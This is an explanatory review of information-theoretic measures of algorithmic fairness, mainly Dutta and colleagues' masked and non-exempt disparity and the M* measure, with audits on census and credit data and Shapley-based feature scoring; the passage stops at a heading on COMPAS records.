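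The dependence is completely hidden only because half of each group scores above the threshold. If 30% did, 30% of the men and 70% of the women would see the advertisement, and I(Z;Ŷ) would be 0.119 bits. An auditor who compared the two rates would think the campaign favored women, even though it excluded every skilled woman.

### Total disparity

To measure this kind of dependence, Dutta and colleagues need a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and of hidden factors. The hidden factors, U_X, are the other influences on the features, such as ability or interests. Dutta and colleagues assume that these factors are independent of gender, Z, and of one another, and that no feature influences Z. Substituting the equations into one another then gives the prediction as a function of gender and the hidden factors alone, Ŷ = h(Z,U_X).

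Under these assumptions, every average difference between men and women in a feature counts as an effect of gender, even if it comes from unequal opportunities or an unrepresentative sample of applicants.

With the equations in hand, one can keep a person's hidden factors, change the person's gender and recompute the prediction. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a model is fair if this never changes the result:

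h(z,u) = h(z′,u) for all z, z′ and u

The advertising campaign violates this criterion, called counterfactual fairness, for all 400 people. A company that hired by coin flip would satisfy it, because the criterion concerns only the influence of Z, not the quality of the decisions.

Dutta and colleagues also draw on the idea of proxy use, which Anupam Datta, Piotr Mardziel and others introduced in 2017. It applies to models whose inner workings people can inspect, such as decision trees. A model uses a proxy if an intermediate quantity inside it carries a lot of information about Z and also affects the output. Dutta and colleagues want to detect proxy use in models whose inner workings are hidden. In the advertising model, the proxy is Z itself, which the model combines with coding skill.

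Their measure of the whole influence is total disparity:

I(Z;(Ŷ,U_X)) = I(Z;Ŷ|U_X) = H(Ŷ|U_X)

The first equality holds because the hidden factors alone carry no information about gender. The second holds because Z and U_X together determine Ŷ, so any uncertainty about the prediction that remains once all the hidden factors are known must come from gender. Total disparity is therefore zero exactly when the model is counterfactually fair.

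When the two groups are equally common, each person whose result would differ in the other group contributes 1 bit to the average in the formula, and everyone else contributes 0. Total disparity is then the share of people whose result depends on their group. In the campaign, everyone's result depends on their group, so total disparity is 1 bit.

Total disparity works well for yes-or-no decisions but less well for scores. A company that adds a thousandth of a point to every man's score has a total disparity of 1 bit, the same as a company that adds fifty points. Dutta and colleagues also define counterfactual causal influence, which does depend on the size of the change. It is the average of |h(Z,U_X) − h(Z′,U_X)|, where Z′ is an independent random draw of gender.

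Visible disparity is I(Z;Ŷ), the part of total disparity that appears in the predictions alone. The remainder is masked disparity:

I(Z;(Ŷ,U_X)) − I(Z;Ŷ) = I(Z;U_X|Ŷ)

The campaign has no visible disparity and 1 bit of masked disparity. Knowing only that a person saw the advertisement doesn't help anyone guess the person's gender, but also knowing the person's test score reveals it with certainty.

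### When the mask is a critical feature and when it is not

Suppose that the coding score is the critical feature Xc and gender is the general feature Xg. Within each score group, high or low, the decision reveals gender completely, so I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) is 1 bit. Because all of this information is synergy, unique information is zero, and only conditional mutual information detects the campaign's dependence on gender.

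Now suppose the company has declared no feature critical. With nothing to condition on, I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) equals I(Z;Ŷ), which is 0. Conditional statistical parity now holds, even though the company shows the advertisement to the same people as before.

An auditor who suspected that coding skill was masking gender could condition on skill anyway, and would find 1 bit of dependence on gender. Justifiable fairness also conditions on larger sets of features, so it would detect this dependence without any prior suspicion, provided that skill and gender are separate features. If they are two digits of a single number, conditioning on the whole number determines the decision, and no dependence remains to detect unless the auditor knows in advance to split the digits.

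Dutta and colleagues consider the campaign unfair even when coding skill is not critical, because it still keeps the advertisement from high-scoring women. The argument is weaker here than in the first version, because if coding skill makes no difference to who could use the job, the company has left out half the men and half the women for reasons unrelated to the job.

If U is instead a coin flip, the equation is still Ŷ = Z⊕U, but every man and every woman has an even chance of seeing the advertisement. Dutta and colleagues accept that a random mask like this may be harmless and could even prevent discrimination. They would object if U recorded whether a person's income was above a threshold. Their conference paper gives the example of an advertisement for expensive housing that a company shows to white people with high incomes and black people with low incomes. Since the equations are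 the same for the coin and for income, no formula in Z, U and Ŷ can separate the two cases without knowledge of what U stands for.

### Two features that reveal gender together

Another approach traces the routes by which gender reaches a decision and permits some of them, as in Silvia Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness. Dutta and colleagues adapt this criterion by permitting the routes that pass through critical features. An auditor checks the other routes by replacing gender, Z, with an independent draw, Z′, wherever it enters a general feature directly, and seeing whether the prediction changes. This check gives the answers Dutta and colleagues want for both versions of the advertising campaign and for the hiring models with a biased coding test (Model 1) and a biased aptitude test (Model 2).

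It breaks down for a company whose coding test gives men an extra point, Xc = Z + U, where U is ability. The company also has an aptitude test that measures the same ability without bias, Xg = U. Its model subtracts one from the other:

Ŷ = Xc − Xg = (Z + U) − U = Z

The company hires every man and no woman. Gender does not affect the aptitude test, so it affects the decision only through the coding test. An auditor who checked the causal paths would exempt the entire disparity.

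The coding test cannot account for all of the 1 bit that the decision reveals about gender. The test reveals the gender of only half the applicants, those who do not score 1, so it carries 0.5 bits about gender. The aptitude test carries none on its own. Together the two tests carry 1 bit, of which 0.5 bits are unique to the coding test and 0.5 bits are synergistic.

Dutta and colleagues call this "disparity amplification by unmasking". Variation in ability partly hides gender in the coding score, and the aptitude test lets the model remove that variation. They count the synergistic part as non-exempt because both features contributed to it. Unique information gives the same answer here because Uni(Z:Ŷ|Xc) is 0.5 bits.

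Checking routes can also produce a false alarm. An example is the earlier model that takes gender as a general feature and subtracts the men's extra point, Ŷ = (Z + U) − Z = U. If an auditor changes gender only on the general route, the output becomes U + Z − Z′, which differs from U whenever Z and Z′ differ. The auditor would then report an influence of gender that the complete model does not have, unless they had checked total disparity first.

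### Six properties and a causal measure

From these cases and the three hiring models, Dutta and colleagues derive six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have:

1. If changing gender never changes anyone's prediction, the measure is zero.
2. If the prediction has unique information about gender that the critical features lack, the measure is positive.
3. The measure is positive for the advertising campaign, whether or not coding skill is critical. It is zero if the critical features separate gender from the prediction in the sense described below.
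4. If no feature is critical, the measure equals total disparity.
5. Declaring another feature critical never increases the measure.
6. If every feature is critical, the measure is zero.

The separation in property 3 requires dividing the hidden factors into two sets, Ua and Ub, so that gender and Ua carry no information about the prediction and Ub once the critical features are known. In Model 1, where the final score is the coding score plus general knowledge, Ua is coding ability and Ub is general knowledge. Once the coding score is known, neither gender nor coding ability helps predict how much general knowledge will add to the final score. No such division exists for the company that hires only men, because ability affects its coding test and also affects the decision separately through the aptitude test.

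The measure that Dutta and colleagues propose, M*, builds this division into unique information:

M* = min over (Ua,Ub) of Uni((Z,Ua):(Ŷ,Ub)|Xc)

The target is gender together with some of the hidden factors. The first source is the prediction together with the remaining hidden factors, and the second is the set of critical features. The minimum is over every way of dividing the hidden factors between the target and the first source.

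M* is at most Uni(Z:(Ŷ,U_X)|Xc), the value obtained by putting all the hidden factors in Ub. That value cannot exceed total disparity, so M* is zero for any counterfactually fair model. M* is also at least Uni(Z:Ŷ|Xc), because dropping Ua from the target and Ub from the source cannot increase unique information. An auditor can compute this lower bound from data.

Model 2 is small enough to work out in full. Its critical feature is coding ability, Xc = U₁, and its final score is Ŷ = Z + U₁ + U₂, where U₂ is general knowledge. There are four ways to divide the two hidden factors:

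| Ua, on the side of gender | Ub, on the side of the prediction | Unique information |
|---|---|---|
| None | Coding ability and knowledge | 1 bit |
| Coding ability | Knowledge | 1 bit |
| Knowledge | Coding ability | 1.5 bits |
| Coding ability and knowledge | None | 1.5 bits |

In the first row, an observer who has the final score and both hidden factors can recover gender exactly by subtracting the factors from the score. This gives 1 bit of information about gender, none of it redundant, because the coding test contains no information about gender. In the second row, the observer learns coding ability from the test and knowledge from Ub, and can again recover gender from the score.

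In the last two rows, the observer can recover only Z + U₂, the sum of gender and knowledge. This sum equals 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Part of that information is about knowledge rather than gender, because the target now includes knowledge.

The minimum is 1 bit, so M* = 1. Of this, 0.311 bits are visible, which is the unique information found earlier. The other 0.689 bits are masked, and they are the uncertainty about gender that remains after someone sees the final score.

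Dutta and colleagues do not claim that M* is the only measure with the six properties, or that the six are enough. The properties specify when the measure must be zero or positive and how it may change as the list of critical features grows. They determine its size only when there are no critical features. A variant that divides the hidden factors using functions, instead of sorting them into two sets, has the same properties.

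M* also has no operational meaning yet. Entropy gives the smallest average number of bits needed to store data without loss, but nobody has identified a similar task for M*. M* is also hard to compute, because the number of divisions doubles with each hidden factor. With 20 factors there are more than a million divisions, and each requires its own minimization.

### The four parts of total disparity

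Total disparity is now the sum of four parts, none of which can be negative:

- Visible, non-exempt: Uni(Z:Ŷ|Xc)
- Visible, exempt: Red(Z:Ŷ,Xc)
- Masked, non-exempt: M* − Uni(Z:Ŷ|Xc)
- Masked, exempt: whatever remains of the total

The table shows the amounts, in bits, that these definitions give for all the cases so far. The cases include the earlier company that ignores its coding test and hires by hobby, on the assumption that the errors in its test and in the hobby are independent hidden factors.

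| Case | Total | Visible, exempt | Visible, non-exempt | Masked, exempt | Masked, non-exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, biased coding test | 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.689 | 0 |
| Model 2, biased aptitude test | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.689 |
| Model 3, decision on ability alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advertisement, skill critical | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Advertisement, nothing critical | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
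| Coding test minus aptitude test | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hobby model | 1 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.253 | 0.469 |

Dutta and colleagues mistakenly give 0.5 bits of visible disparity and 0.5 bits of masked disparity for Model 1. Its final scores are identical to those of Model 2, for which their own formula gives 0.311 bits. The figure of 0.5 would be right for the coding score alone, before the model adds general knowledge.

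The hobby model shows that knowing the causes only partly fixes the problem with unique information. Unique information is zero, but M* is 0.469 bits, so M* distinguishes this company from the one that uses its coding test. However, the decomposition still exempts the other 0.531 bits, even though the test plays no part in the hobby model's decisions.

M* is the same for a cruder company that ignores the same test and hires every man and no woman. When the decision is gender itself, M* equals H(Z|Xc), the uncertainty about gender that remains after seeing the test result. As with unique information, a more biased test therefore exempts more of the disparity, even though the company doesn't use the test. None of the six properties rules this out.

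### How the measure changed between 2020 and 2021

In their 2020 conference paper, Dutta and colleagues required only four properties, omitting those that cover an empty list of critical features and additions to that list. They also defined total disparity differently, as I(Z;W), where W is the list of predictions that a person of a given gender would receive under every possible combination of hidden factors.

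With two groups, this quantity is either zero or its maximum. If gender changes the prediction for even one combination, the list for men differs from the list for women, so gender can be determined from W. If the groups are equally common, the total is then 1 bit, whether gender affects everyone's result or only one person's in a thousand. The 2021 definition would give 1 bit in the first case and 0.001 bits in the second.

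In 2020, the non-exempt part was the overlap between I(Z;W) and I(Z;Ŷ|Xc), which Dutta and colleagues prove equal to I(W;Ŷ|Xc) in the extended version of the paper. With two groups, it equals I(Z;Ŷ|Xc), except that it is zero when gender influences nobody. For Model 2, it is 0.5 bits, half the value of M*.

That exception only narrowly removed the false alarm for Model 3, where the coding test is biased but the company decides on ability alone. If the company instead decides on gender for a random 1% of applicants and on ability for the rest, the 2020 measure jumps from 0 to 0.46 bits. In the same case, total disparity under the 2021 definition is 0.01 bits, and M* cannot exceed it.

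Dutta and colleagues also changed how they treat masks. In 2020, they exempted any case where I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) was zero. This exempted the coin flip, but also the advertising campaign when coding skill was not critical. They offered a modified measure for users who could list the hidden factors whose masking should count. M* counts masks of every kind, so it gives a disparity of 1 bit for both the campaign and the coin flip. Dutta and colleagues leave to future work how users might again specify which masks they accept.

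### Why the data cannot settle the matter

M* requires the causal model, which an auditor rarely has. Dutta and colleagues prove that no observational measure, meaning one computed from the joint distribution of Z, Xc, Xg and Ŷ, can have all six properties. The proof uses two companies with the same data.

Both companies use gender as the general feature, Xg = Z, and both run the model Ŷ = Xc⊕Xg. At one company, the coding test records ability correctly for women and backwards for men, so Xc = Z⊕U. The model reverses the men's results again, and its decision is ability, Ŷ = U. At the other company, the test is accurate for everyone, Xc = U. There the same model reverses the men's correct results, and Ŷ = Z⊕U. Gender and ability are independent fair coin flips at both companies, so each row below describes a quarter of the applicants:

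| Z | Xc | Xg | Ŷ | Ability if the test is backwards for men | Ability if the test is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An auditor sees only the first four columns, which are the same for both companies. With the backwards test, gender has no influence on the decision, so property 1 requires the measure to be zero. With the accurate test, the case matches the advertising campaign, so property 3 requires the measure to be positive. A measure computed from only those four columns has the same value for both companies, so it cannot satisfy both properties.

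Dropping property 1 would not help, because property 3 leads to the same contradiction by itself. This happens when no feature is declared critical and the test result is treated as a second general feature. With the backwards test, gender is independent of the decision and ability together, so property 3 requires a value of zero. With the accurate test, it requires a positive value, even though the data are again the same.

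Access to the model does not help either. Changing applicants' test results one at a time would expose the hobby model, but here it has the same effect at both companies because they run the same model. The companies differ in how the test scores came about.

The result also shows that synergy alone cannot establish whether gender affected a decision. In both cases the decision and the test result each carry no information about gender, but together they reveal it completely, so the decomposition gives 1 bit of synergy. Yet gender reverses the decision for every applicant at one company and never affects it at the other. Dutta and colleagues therefore say that synergy in real data may indicate either masked discrimination or a false alarm, and that telling them apart may require some causal knowledge.

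They also prove that masked disparity exists exactly when some variable G, computed from the hidden factors alone, makes I(Z;Ŷ|G) larger than I(Z;Ŷ). So an auditor should condition on something that gender does not influence, and checking that it is statistically independent of gender isn't enough. For example, the result of the backwards test is independent of gender, since half of the men and half of the women pass, yet changing an applicant's gender would reverse their result.

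The causal model can also matter in less contrived cases. Suppose a company hires 80% of men and 20% of women. It might hire 20% of people and reject another 20% whatever their gender, and hire the remaining 60% only if they are men. Total disparity is then 0.6 bits. Or it might hire 80% of people only if they are men and the other 20% only if they are women, which makes total disparity 1 bit. The hiring rates and the visible disparity of 0.278 bits are the same in both cases.

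An auditor could assume more about the causes. In the conference paper, Dutta and colleagues suggest using I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) when "certain faithfulness assumptions" let the auditor rule out influences of gender that cancel each other. Faithfulness usually means that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent. Assuming this strict form would rule out the backwards test, but also the advertising campaign, where gender affects every decision yet is statistically independent of the decisions. An auditor looking for masked discrimination would need a weaker assumption.

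Additional data can sometimes settle the question instead. If the auditor of the two companies had samples of applicants' code, they could compare these with the test results, separately for men and women, to see whether the men who passed were the ones who could program.

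## Auditing and training models on census income and credit data

Because observed data cannot settle whether gender influenced a decision, Dutta and colleagues tested their measures in two settings. They simulated four job advertisements and wrote the causal equations themselves, so they could check results against the causal measure M*. They then used two public datasets, one on incomes and one on loans, whose causal equations are unknown.

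The procedure was much the same throughout:

1. Train a neural network to predict the label, with no fairness penalty.
2. Run the network on separate test data and sort continuous values, such as its output scores, into discrete bins.
3. Count how often each combination of Z, Ŷ and Xc occurs, and compute the information components from those frequencies with dit, a Python package for information theory.
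4. Retrain the network with a penalty and measure again.

### Penalties built from correlations

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, and computing unique information exactly at each step would mean solving a minimization every time. Dutta and colleagues instead used formulas that need only correlations. With ρ for the correlation between Z and Ŷ, the parity penalty is

Ĩ(Z;Ŷ) = −½ log(1 − ρ²)

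The tilde marks an approximation, which is exact when Z and Ŷ are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. An attribute with only two values is never Gaussian, but the formula can still be fairly accurate. At North Bank, where ρ is 0.4, it gives 0.126 bits, and the true value is 0.119 bits.

The correlation penalty can also fail badly, because with two groups the correlation is zero whenever their average scores are equal. Suppose a network gives every woman a score of 0.5, half the men 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so the penalty is zero, but each person's gender can be determined from their score. A lender with a cutoff of 0.6 would approve half the men and no women.

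For the conditional penalty, they sort people into bins by the critical feature, find the correlation ρᵢ within each bin, and average:

Ĩ(Z;Ŷ|Xc) = −½ Σᵢ Pr(Xc in bin i) log(1 − ρᵢ²)

Grouping people by the true label Y instead gives an equalized-odds penalty. An extended conditional penalty groups them by both Xc and X′, a general feature the auditor suspects of masking Z.

The unique-information penalty is

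Ĩ(Z;Ŷ) − min{Ĩ(Z;Ŷ), Ĩ(Z;Xc)}

The subtracted term stands for redundancy and comes from *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (Barrett, 2014). Barrett proved that for jointly Gaussian variables with a one-dimensional target, redundancy equals the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target, regardless of how strongly the sources correlate with each other. The result covers every decomposition in which redundant and unique information depend only on how each source separately relates to the target, including those of Williams and Beer and of Bertschinger and colleagues.

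### What the unique-information penalty permits

The unique-information penalty is positive only while the output correlates more strongly with Z than the critical feature does. If the correlations are 0.4 for the output and 0.3 for the critical feature, the penalty is 0.126 − 0.068 = 0.058 bits. Once the output's correlation drops to 0.3, the penalty is zero, whichever features the network uses. So the network could reach zero penalty by ignoring the critical feature and using a proxy, as the company that hired by hobby did. The formula squares the correlations, so their direction doesn't affect the penalty. It would still be zero if the critical feature favored men and the model favored women just as strongly.

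Training cannot change Ĩ(Z;Xc), which depends only on the data. The unique-information penalty therefore equals the parity penalty minus a constant above the threshold, where the two have the same gradient, and has zero gradient below it. As a result, the penalty does not steer the network away from proxies and toward the critical feature.

In the earlier simulated advertisement for an editing job, native English speakers had an extra point on writing (the critical feature) and browsing history but not on proximity. Suppose each feature also has independent random variation with a variance of 1, and the model's score is the sum of the three features. The score's squared correlation with native-speaker status is then 0.25, compared with 0.20 for writing alone. Raising the weight on proximity from 1 to 1.41 lowers the correlation enough to bring the penalty to zero, even though browsing history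 still has the same weight as writing.

Like the approximation, the exact unique information is zero after the change, because the two groups' averages are then one standard deviation apart in both the model's score and the writing score.

In other cases the formula misses unique information that the exact definition detects. Suppose a critical feature reveals the gender of 30% of men and 30% of women and nothing about anyone else's. It carries 0.3 bits about gender, more than the 0.119 bits in North Bank's decisions, so the penalty on those decisions would be zero. But decisions based only on this feature could produce a gap in approval rates of at most 30 points, and the bank's gap is 40. The bank's decisions therefore contain some unique information. An audit with dit could find this information after training with the penalty had left it in place.

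### Four advertisements with known causes

In each simulation, a network selects who sees a job advertisement. Without penalties, all four networks match the labels on about 99% of the test data.

The reporter example uses the same Z and three features as the editing job. The labels again come from the sum of the features, so the network learns all four kinds of disparity: visible exempt, visible non-exempt, masked exempt and masked non-exempt.

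**Partisan editor.** Z is political inclination. A newspaper prefers good writers who share its politics, but to look neutral, it also shows the advertisement to poor writers with the opposite politics. This is a noisier version of the campaign that excluded skilled women, with writing as the critical feature. Nearly all the disparity is masked and non-exempt.

**Website manager.** The newspaper follows the same strategy for a job with no critical features. Masked, non-exempt disparity dominates again.

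In the fairly labeled editor case, native speakers again get an extra point on writing, the critical feature, but the labels depend only on writing skill and interest in current events. Total disparity is much lower than in the other three cases.

The table shows what each penalty did when Dutta and colleagues retrained the networks.

| Advertisement | Parity | Equalized odds | Unique information | Conditional | Extended conditional |
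|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Reduces disparity at a high cost in accuracy | Little effect | Reduces it at a lower cost | Slightly better than unique information | Better still |
| Partisan editor | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Website manager | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Reduces it |
| Fairly labeled editor | No false alarm | No false alarm | No false alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

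The equalized-odds penalty has little to work with in the reporter case, because the network reproduces the biased labels almost perfectly.

The advantage of the unique-information penalty over the parity penalty in the same case is harder to explain. Both depend on the network's weights only through ρ, so if training succeeds fully, either should give the smallest possible prediction error at whatever correlation it ends with. The unique-information penalty can prevent an unnecessary loss of accuracy by switching off early, but its formula does not explain why it would reach the same level of M* while losing less accuracy. The difference may come from the training runs.

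For the website manager, the conditional and unique-information penalties both reduce to the parity penalty because there is no critical feature. Dutta and Hamman (2023), in *A Review of Partial Information Decomposition in Algorithmic Fairness and Explainability*, list as a desirable property that unique information equals I(Z;Ŷ) when no feature is critical. In this simulation, that property leaves the newspaper's political screening undetected.

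Only the extended penalty reduced the disparity there, and it did so because the researchers chose writing, the feature that masks Z, as X′. They knew which feature masks Z because they had written the equations, whereas an auditor of a real newspaper would have to guess.

The false alarm for the fairly labeled editor arises in the same way as the one for Model 3, the company that hired on ability despite a biased coding test. Training with the conditional penalties significantly lowered the editor model's accuracy and slightly increased M*. In the other three simulations, lower accuracy partly meant departing from biased past decisions, but here the labels were fair, so it meant worse predictions.

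This simulation also suggests that using a proxy is not always unfair. The network's general features include interest in English-language websites, which equals native-speaker status plus interest in current events, and interest in current events alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives Z exactly, and the network can then use Z to take the extra point off native speakers' writing scores. A ban on combinations of features that reveal Z would prevent that correction.

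The simulations confirm that the measures behave as the theory predicts in cases designed to distinguish them, but they do not show how common masked disparity or harmless synergy is among real employers.

### Predicting income from census records

The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 American census survey, and Kamishima and colleagues also took their census records from it. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Dutta and colleagues used gender as Z and weekly working hours as the critical feature. Their network had three hidden layers of 32 units each and produced an output between 0 and 1, which a lender might use to decide on a loan.

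The network's inputs included every feature except gender. One of these features, a person's relationship to others in the household, includes the values "husband" and "wife", so the network had a nearly perfect proxy for the gender of many married people.

They trained one network without a penalty and four with different penalties, all at a weight of λ = 4. The unpenalized network had high values of both I(Z;Ŷ) and I(Z;Ŷ|Xc), and the conditional quantity contained both unique and synergistic information. The penalties had these effects:

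| Penalty | Mutual information, I(Z;Ŷ) | Conditional information and its two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Falls | Conditional information is now higher than I(Z;Ŷ) |
| Conditional | Remains higher than conditional information | Unique and synergistic information both fall |
| Unique information | Falls only modestly | Unique information falls, but conditional information falls only modestly |
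| Equalized odds | Some remains | Some unique information remains |

In networks trained with the parity penalty, conditional information exceeds mutual information, so synergy exceeds redundancy. Working hours could explain this. Men in the data work longer hours on average, and longer hours tend to go with higher incomes. If a network gives men and women the same average score, it will tend to score women higher than men who work the same hours. Conditioning on hours then reveals a dependence on gender that the averages do not show.

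Whether this is unfair depends on why men and women work different hours and whether hours should count, which the information components cannot show.

With the conditional penalty, redundancy instead exceeds synergy. Working hours could account for much of the remaining dependence on gender.

The network trained with the unique-information penalty is the hardest to interpret. Its predictions still reveal a good deal about gender. Because unique information is now low, the decomposition classes most of what they reveal as redundant with working hours and therefore exempt. As with the hobby model, neither the penalty nor the later audit shows whether the network gets its information about gender from working hours or from the husband and wife categories.

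The choice of hours worked as the critical feature also needs a defense. An employer might justify paying more for longer hours, but that doesn't automatically justify a gender gap in a lender's loans. Dutta and colleagues chose the feature to demonstrate the method and did not argue that a court would accept it.

The income threshold also affects the results. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994, but at the 89th percentile for women and the 88th for Black people. Almost all women and Black people in the data therefore fall below it, and models tend to be more accurate for them than for others, the reverse of the usual pattern. With a threshold of around $25,000, close to the median, achieving statistical parity reduced accuracy significantly more. An audit at one threshold is weak evidence about the trade-off between parity and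 accuracy at another, or about lending.

### Predicting credit risk from German loans

Dutta and colleagues repeated the exercise on German Credit, a dataset that labels a bank's customers as good or bad credit risks. The critical feature was the number of existing credits a customer had at the bank, and Z was gender. They removed gender and marital status from the inputs and trained a network with two hidden layers of 124 units each.

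The results broadly resembled those for Adult. The parity penalty reduced I(Z;Ŷ) without much reducing I(Z;Ŷ|Xc). The conditional penalty reduced unique and synergistic information, while the unique-information penalty mainly reduced unique information. The network trained with the equalized-odds penalty retained a good deal of all four quantities.

However, the data do not record gender reliably. According to the notes to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, a single code covers both single men and women who are not single. The original documentation had wrongly assigned each code to one sex. Researchers who followed it used a variable that mixes sex with marital status, and no later processing can separate the two. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, calls experiments that extract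 sex from this dataset "noisy at best".

The audit can still show that the penalties reduce the quantities they target, since any two-valued column would work for this, but it is not good evidence about how credit decisions treat women.

The critical feature, the number of credits, is also crude. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, it is available only in grouped form because the original values are not available. The dataset contains 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, with bad loans heavily overrepresented, and a test set drawn from it is small for estimating several information components. The data also include only loans that the bank approved, so the audit cannot detect a gender disparity in the bank's refusals.

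The same survey counts 118 uses of Adult and 35 of German Credit in fairness research, and suggests that the datasets are popular partly because their use in influential papers gave other researchers an incentive to use them too. Using familiar data makes methods easier to compare and reassures readers that nobody invented the data to suit an algorithm, but it does little to show that a method would work on a lender's current applicants.

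### Newer data and larger models

Searches of arXiv for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of these critical-feature audits on newer data or larger models. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) apply the decomposition to much larger systems, but they study how the models process information, not whether they discriminate.

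Recent training penalties use mutual information instead of correlations. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) estimates I(Z;Ŷ|Y), which measures the gap from equalized odds, directly from the network's predicted probabilities for each small batch of training data. *MIFair* (2026) also estimates mutual information from batches, and lets developers choose the fairness criterion and define groups by several attributes at once. Direct estimates could help avoid scores that match on average across genders but still reveal gender. Neither method separates unique from synergistic information.

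*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) estimates the conditional mutual information between recorded outcome and group membership in Adult, with confidence intervals. The statistical parity gap in the data is 0.180, but the conditional information given the features is only 0.0008 (95% interval 0.0003 to 0.0014). An auditor who declared all the features critical would therefore excuse nearly the whole gap, including any part that arises through proxies. The paper also notes that features which predict the outcome well do not necessarily make outcome and group independent, so predictive accuracy is a poor guide to which features an auditor should condition on.

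Suitable data for a new audit already exist. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) audits models trained on ACSIncome, a census dataset introduced to replace Adult, and on records that American mortgage lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. For a logistic regression, the statistical parity gap between racial groups was 37 percentage points on ACSIncome and 9.4 points on the mortgage data, where the gap between the sexes was 3.3 points. These are total gaps, and the paper does not estimate how much of them a feature such as working hours or existing debt could account for.

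## Scoring the features in recidivism records

Developers choose a model's inputs before anyone audits the trained model. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021) score the features before training. Each feature gets one score for how much it helps to predict the true label Y and another for how much it could contribute to discrimination. Developers can then drop features whose risk of discrimination outweighs their predictive value. The main test uses criminal records, with race as the sensitive attribute Z and a new arrest within two years as the label.

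In the earlier audits, the target of the decomposition was Z, and one of the sources was the model's prediction. Here, before any model has made a prediction, the target is the label Y, and the sources are a set of features, X_S, and the person's race, Z. Redundant information, Red(Y:X_S,Z), is now the information about a person's label that either those features or race alone would provide. It describes what a model could learn from the records, not what any particular model does with them.

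### The accuracy score

Khodadadian and colleagues reject the obvious measure of a feature's usefulness, its mutual information with the label (I(Y;X_S)), because two identical features would each get full credit, even though a model that has one gains nothing from the other. Unique information has the opposite fault of giving no credit to features that predict the label only in combination.

Their accuracy score therefore counts unique and synergistic information together. With X_rest for all the features outside X_S, it is

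I(Y;X_S|Z,X_rest) = Uni(Y:X_S|(Z,X_rest)) + Syn(Y:X_S,(Z,X_rest))

The score for a set of features X_S is the information about the label that would be lost by going from knowing a person's race and all the features to knowing everything except X_S. It is never negative, and adding a feature to X_S never lowers it. Khodadadian and colleagues assume that race affects the label only through the features, and that causally connected variables are statistically dependent. Under those assumptions, the score is zero exactly when X_S contains no direct cause of the label.

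The accuracy score treats race as already known, so it does not count a feature's ability to predict the label merely by revealing race. That suits the purpose, but the score therefore understates how much a model without access to race would rely on a proxy for race.

### The discrimination score

The discrimination score is a product:

Red(Y:X_S,Z) × I(X_S;Z) × I(X_S;Z|Y)

Khodadadian and colleagues include each factor so that the score is zero in a case where they think a set of features should not count as discriminatory.

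| Factor | Case in which it is zero | Reason for a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Red(Y:X_S,Z) | The features are independent of the label | They are irrelevant to the prediction task |
| I(X_S;Z) | The features are independent of race | They are not a proxy |
| I(X_S;Z given Y) | The features are independent of race among people with the same label | They reveal nothing about race that the label does not |

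The factors are never negative, and adding a feature to X_S never lowers them, so the same is true of their product. If a model's predictions replace the features, the score is zero when the model satisfies either statistical parity or equalized odds.

Plain mutual information, I(X_S;Z), would flag any feature that reveals the sensitive attribute, including South Bank's proxy for gender, which was unrelated to repayment. The product scores that proxy zero. This is reasonable if a developer is about to train a model on repayment records, since the proxy would not help predict repayment. It would be wrong as an assessment of South Bank itself, because its officers used the proxy anyway.

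Redundancy is also zero whenever race and the label are independent. In a dataset where both groups have the same rate of new arrests, every feature would have a discrimination score of zero.

### Averaging over sets of features

Both scores are defined for sets of features, but a developer wants one number per feature. Scoring each feature alone would not work. Two copies of the same feature would each have an accuracy score of zero, because the other copy is always in X_rest.

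Khodadadian and colleagues use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Imagine adding the features one at a time in random order and noting how much the score rises when feature i joins. The Shapley value of i is the average rise over all possible orders. With n features and v for the score of a set, it is

φᵢ = Σ over T of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

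where T runs over every set of the other features, including the empty one. The values add up to the score of the full set, and the two copies now get equal shares of the credit.

The averaging also gives a nonzero score to each feature in the coin-flip pair, N and Z⊕N, which reveal Z only together. Suppose the label matches Z for 89% of people. Each feature alone has a discrimination score of zero because it is independent of Z. The pair scores 0.25, so each feature gets 0.125.

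The risk lies in the combination of the two features, so dropping either would remove all 0.25, but their Shapley values of 0.125 each don't show this. For this sort of reason, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, report three numbers for each feature instead of one: its mutual information with the target, its contribution to synergy, and how much of its information is redundant. They designed the method to explain data and choose features, and a fairness version would still have to include the sensitive attribute.

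### The COMPAS records

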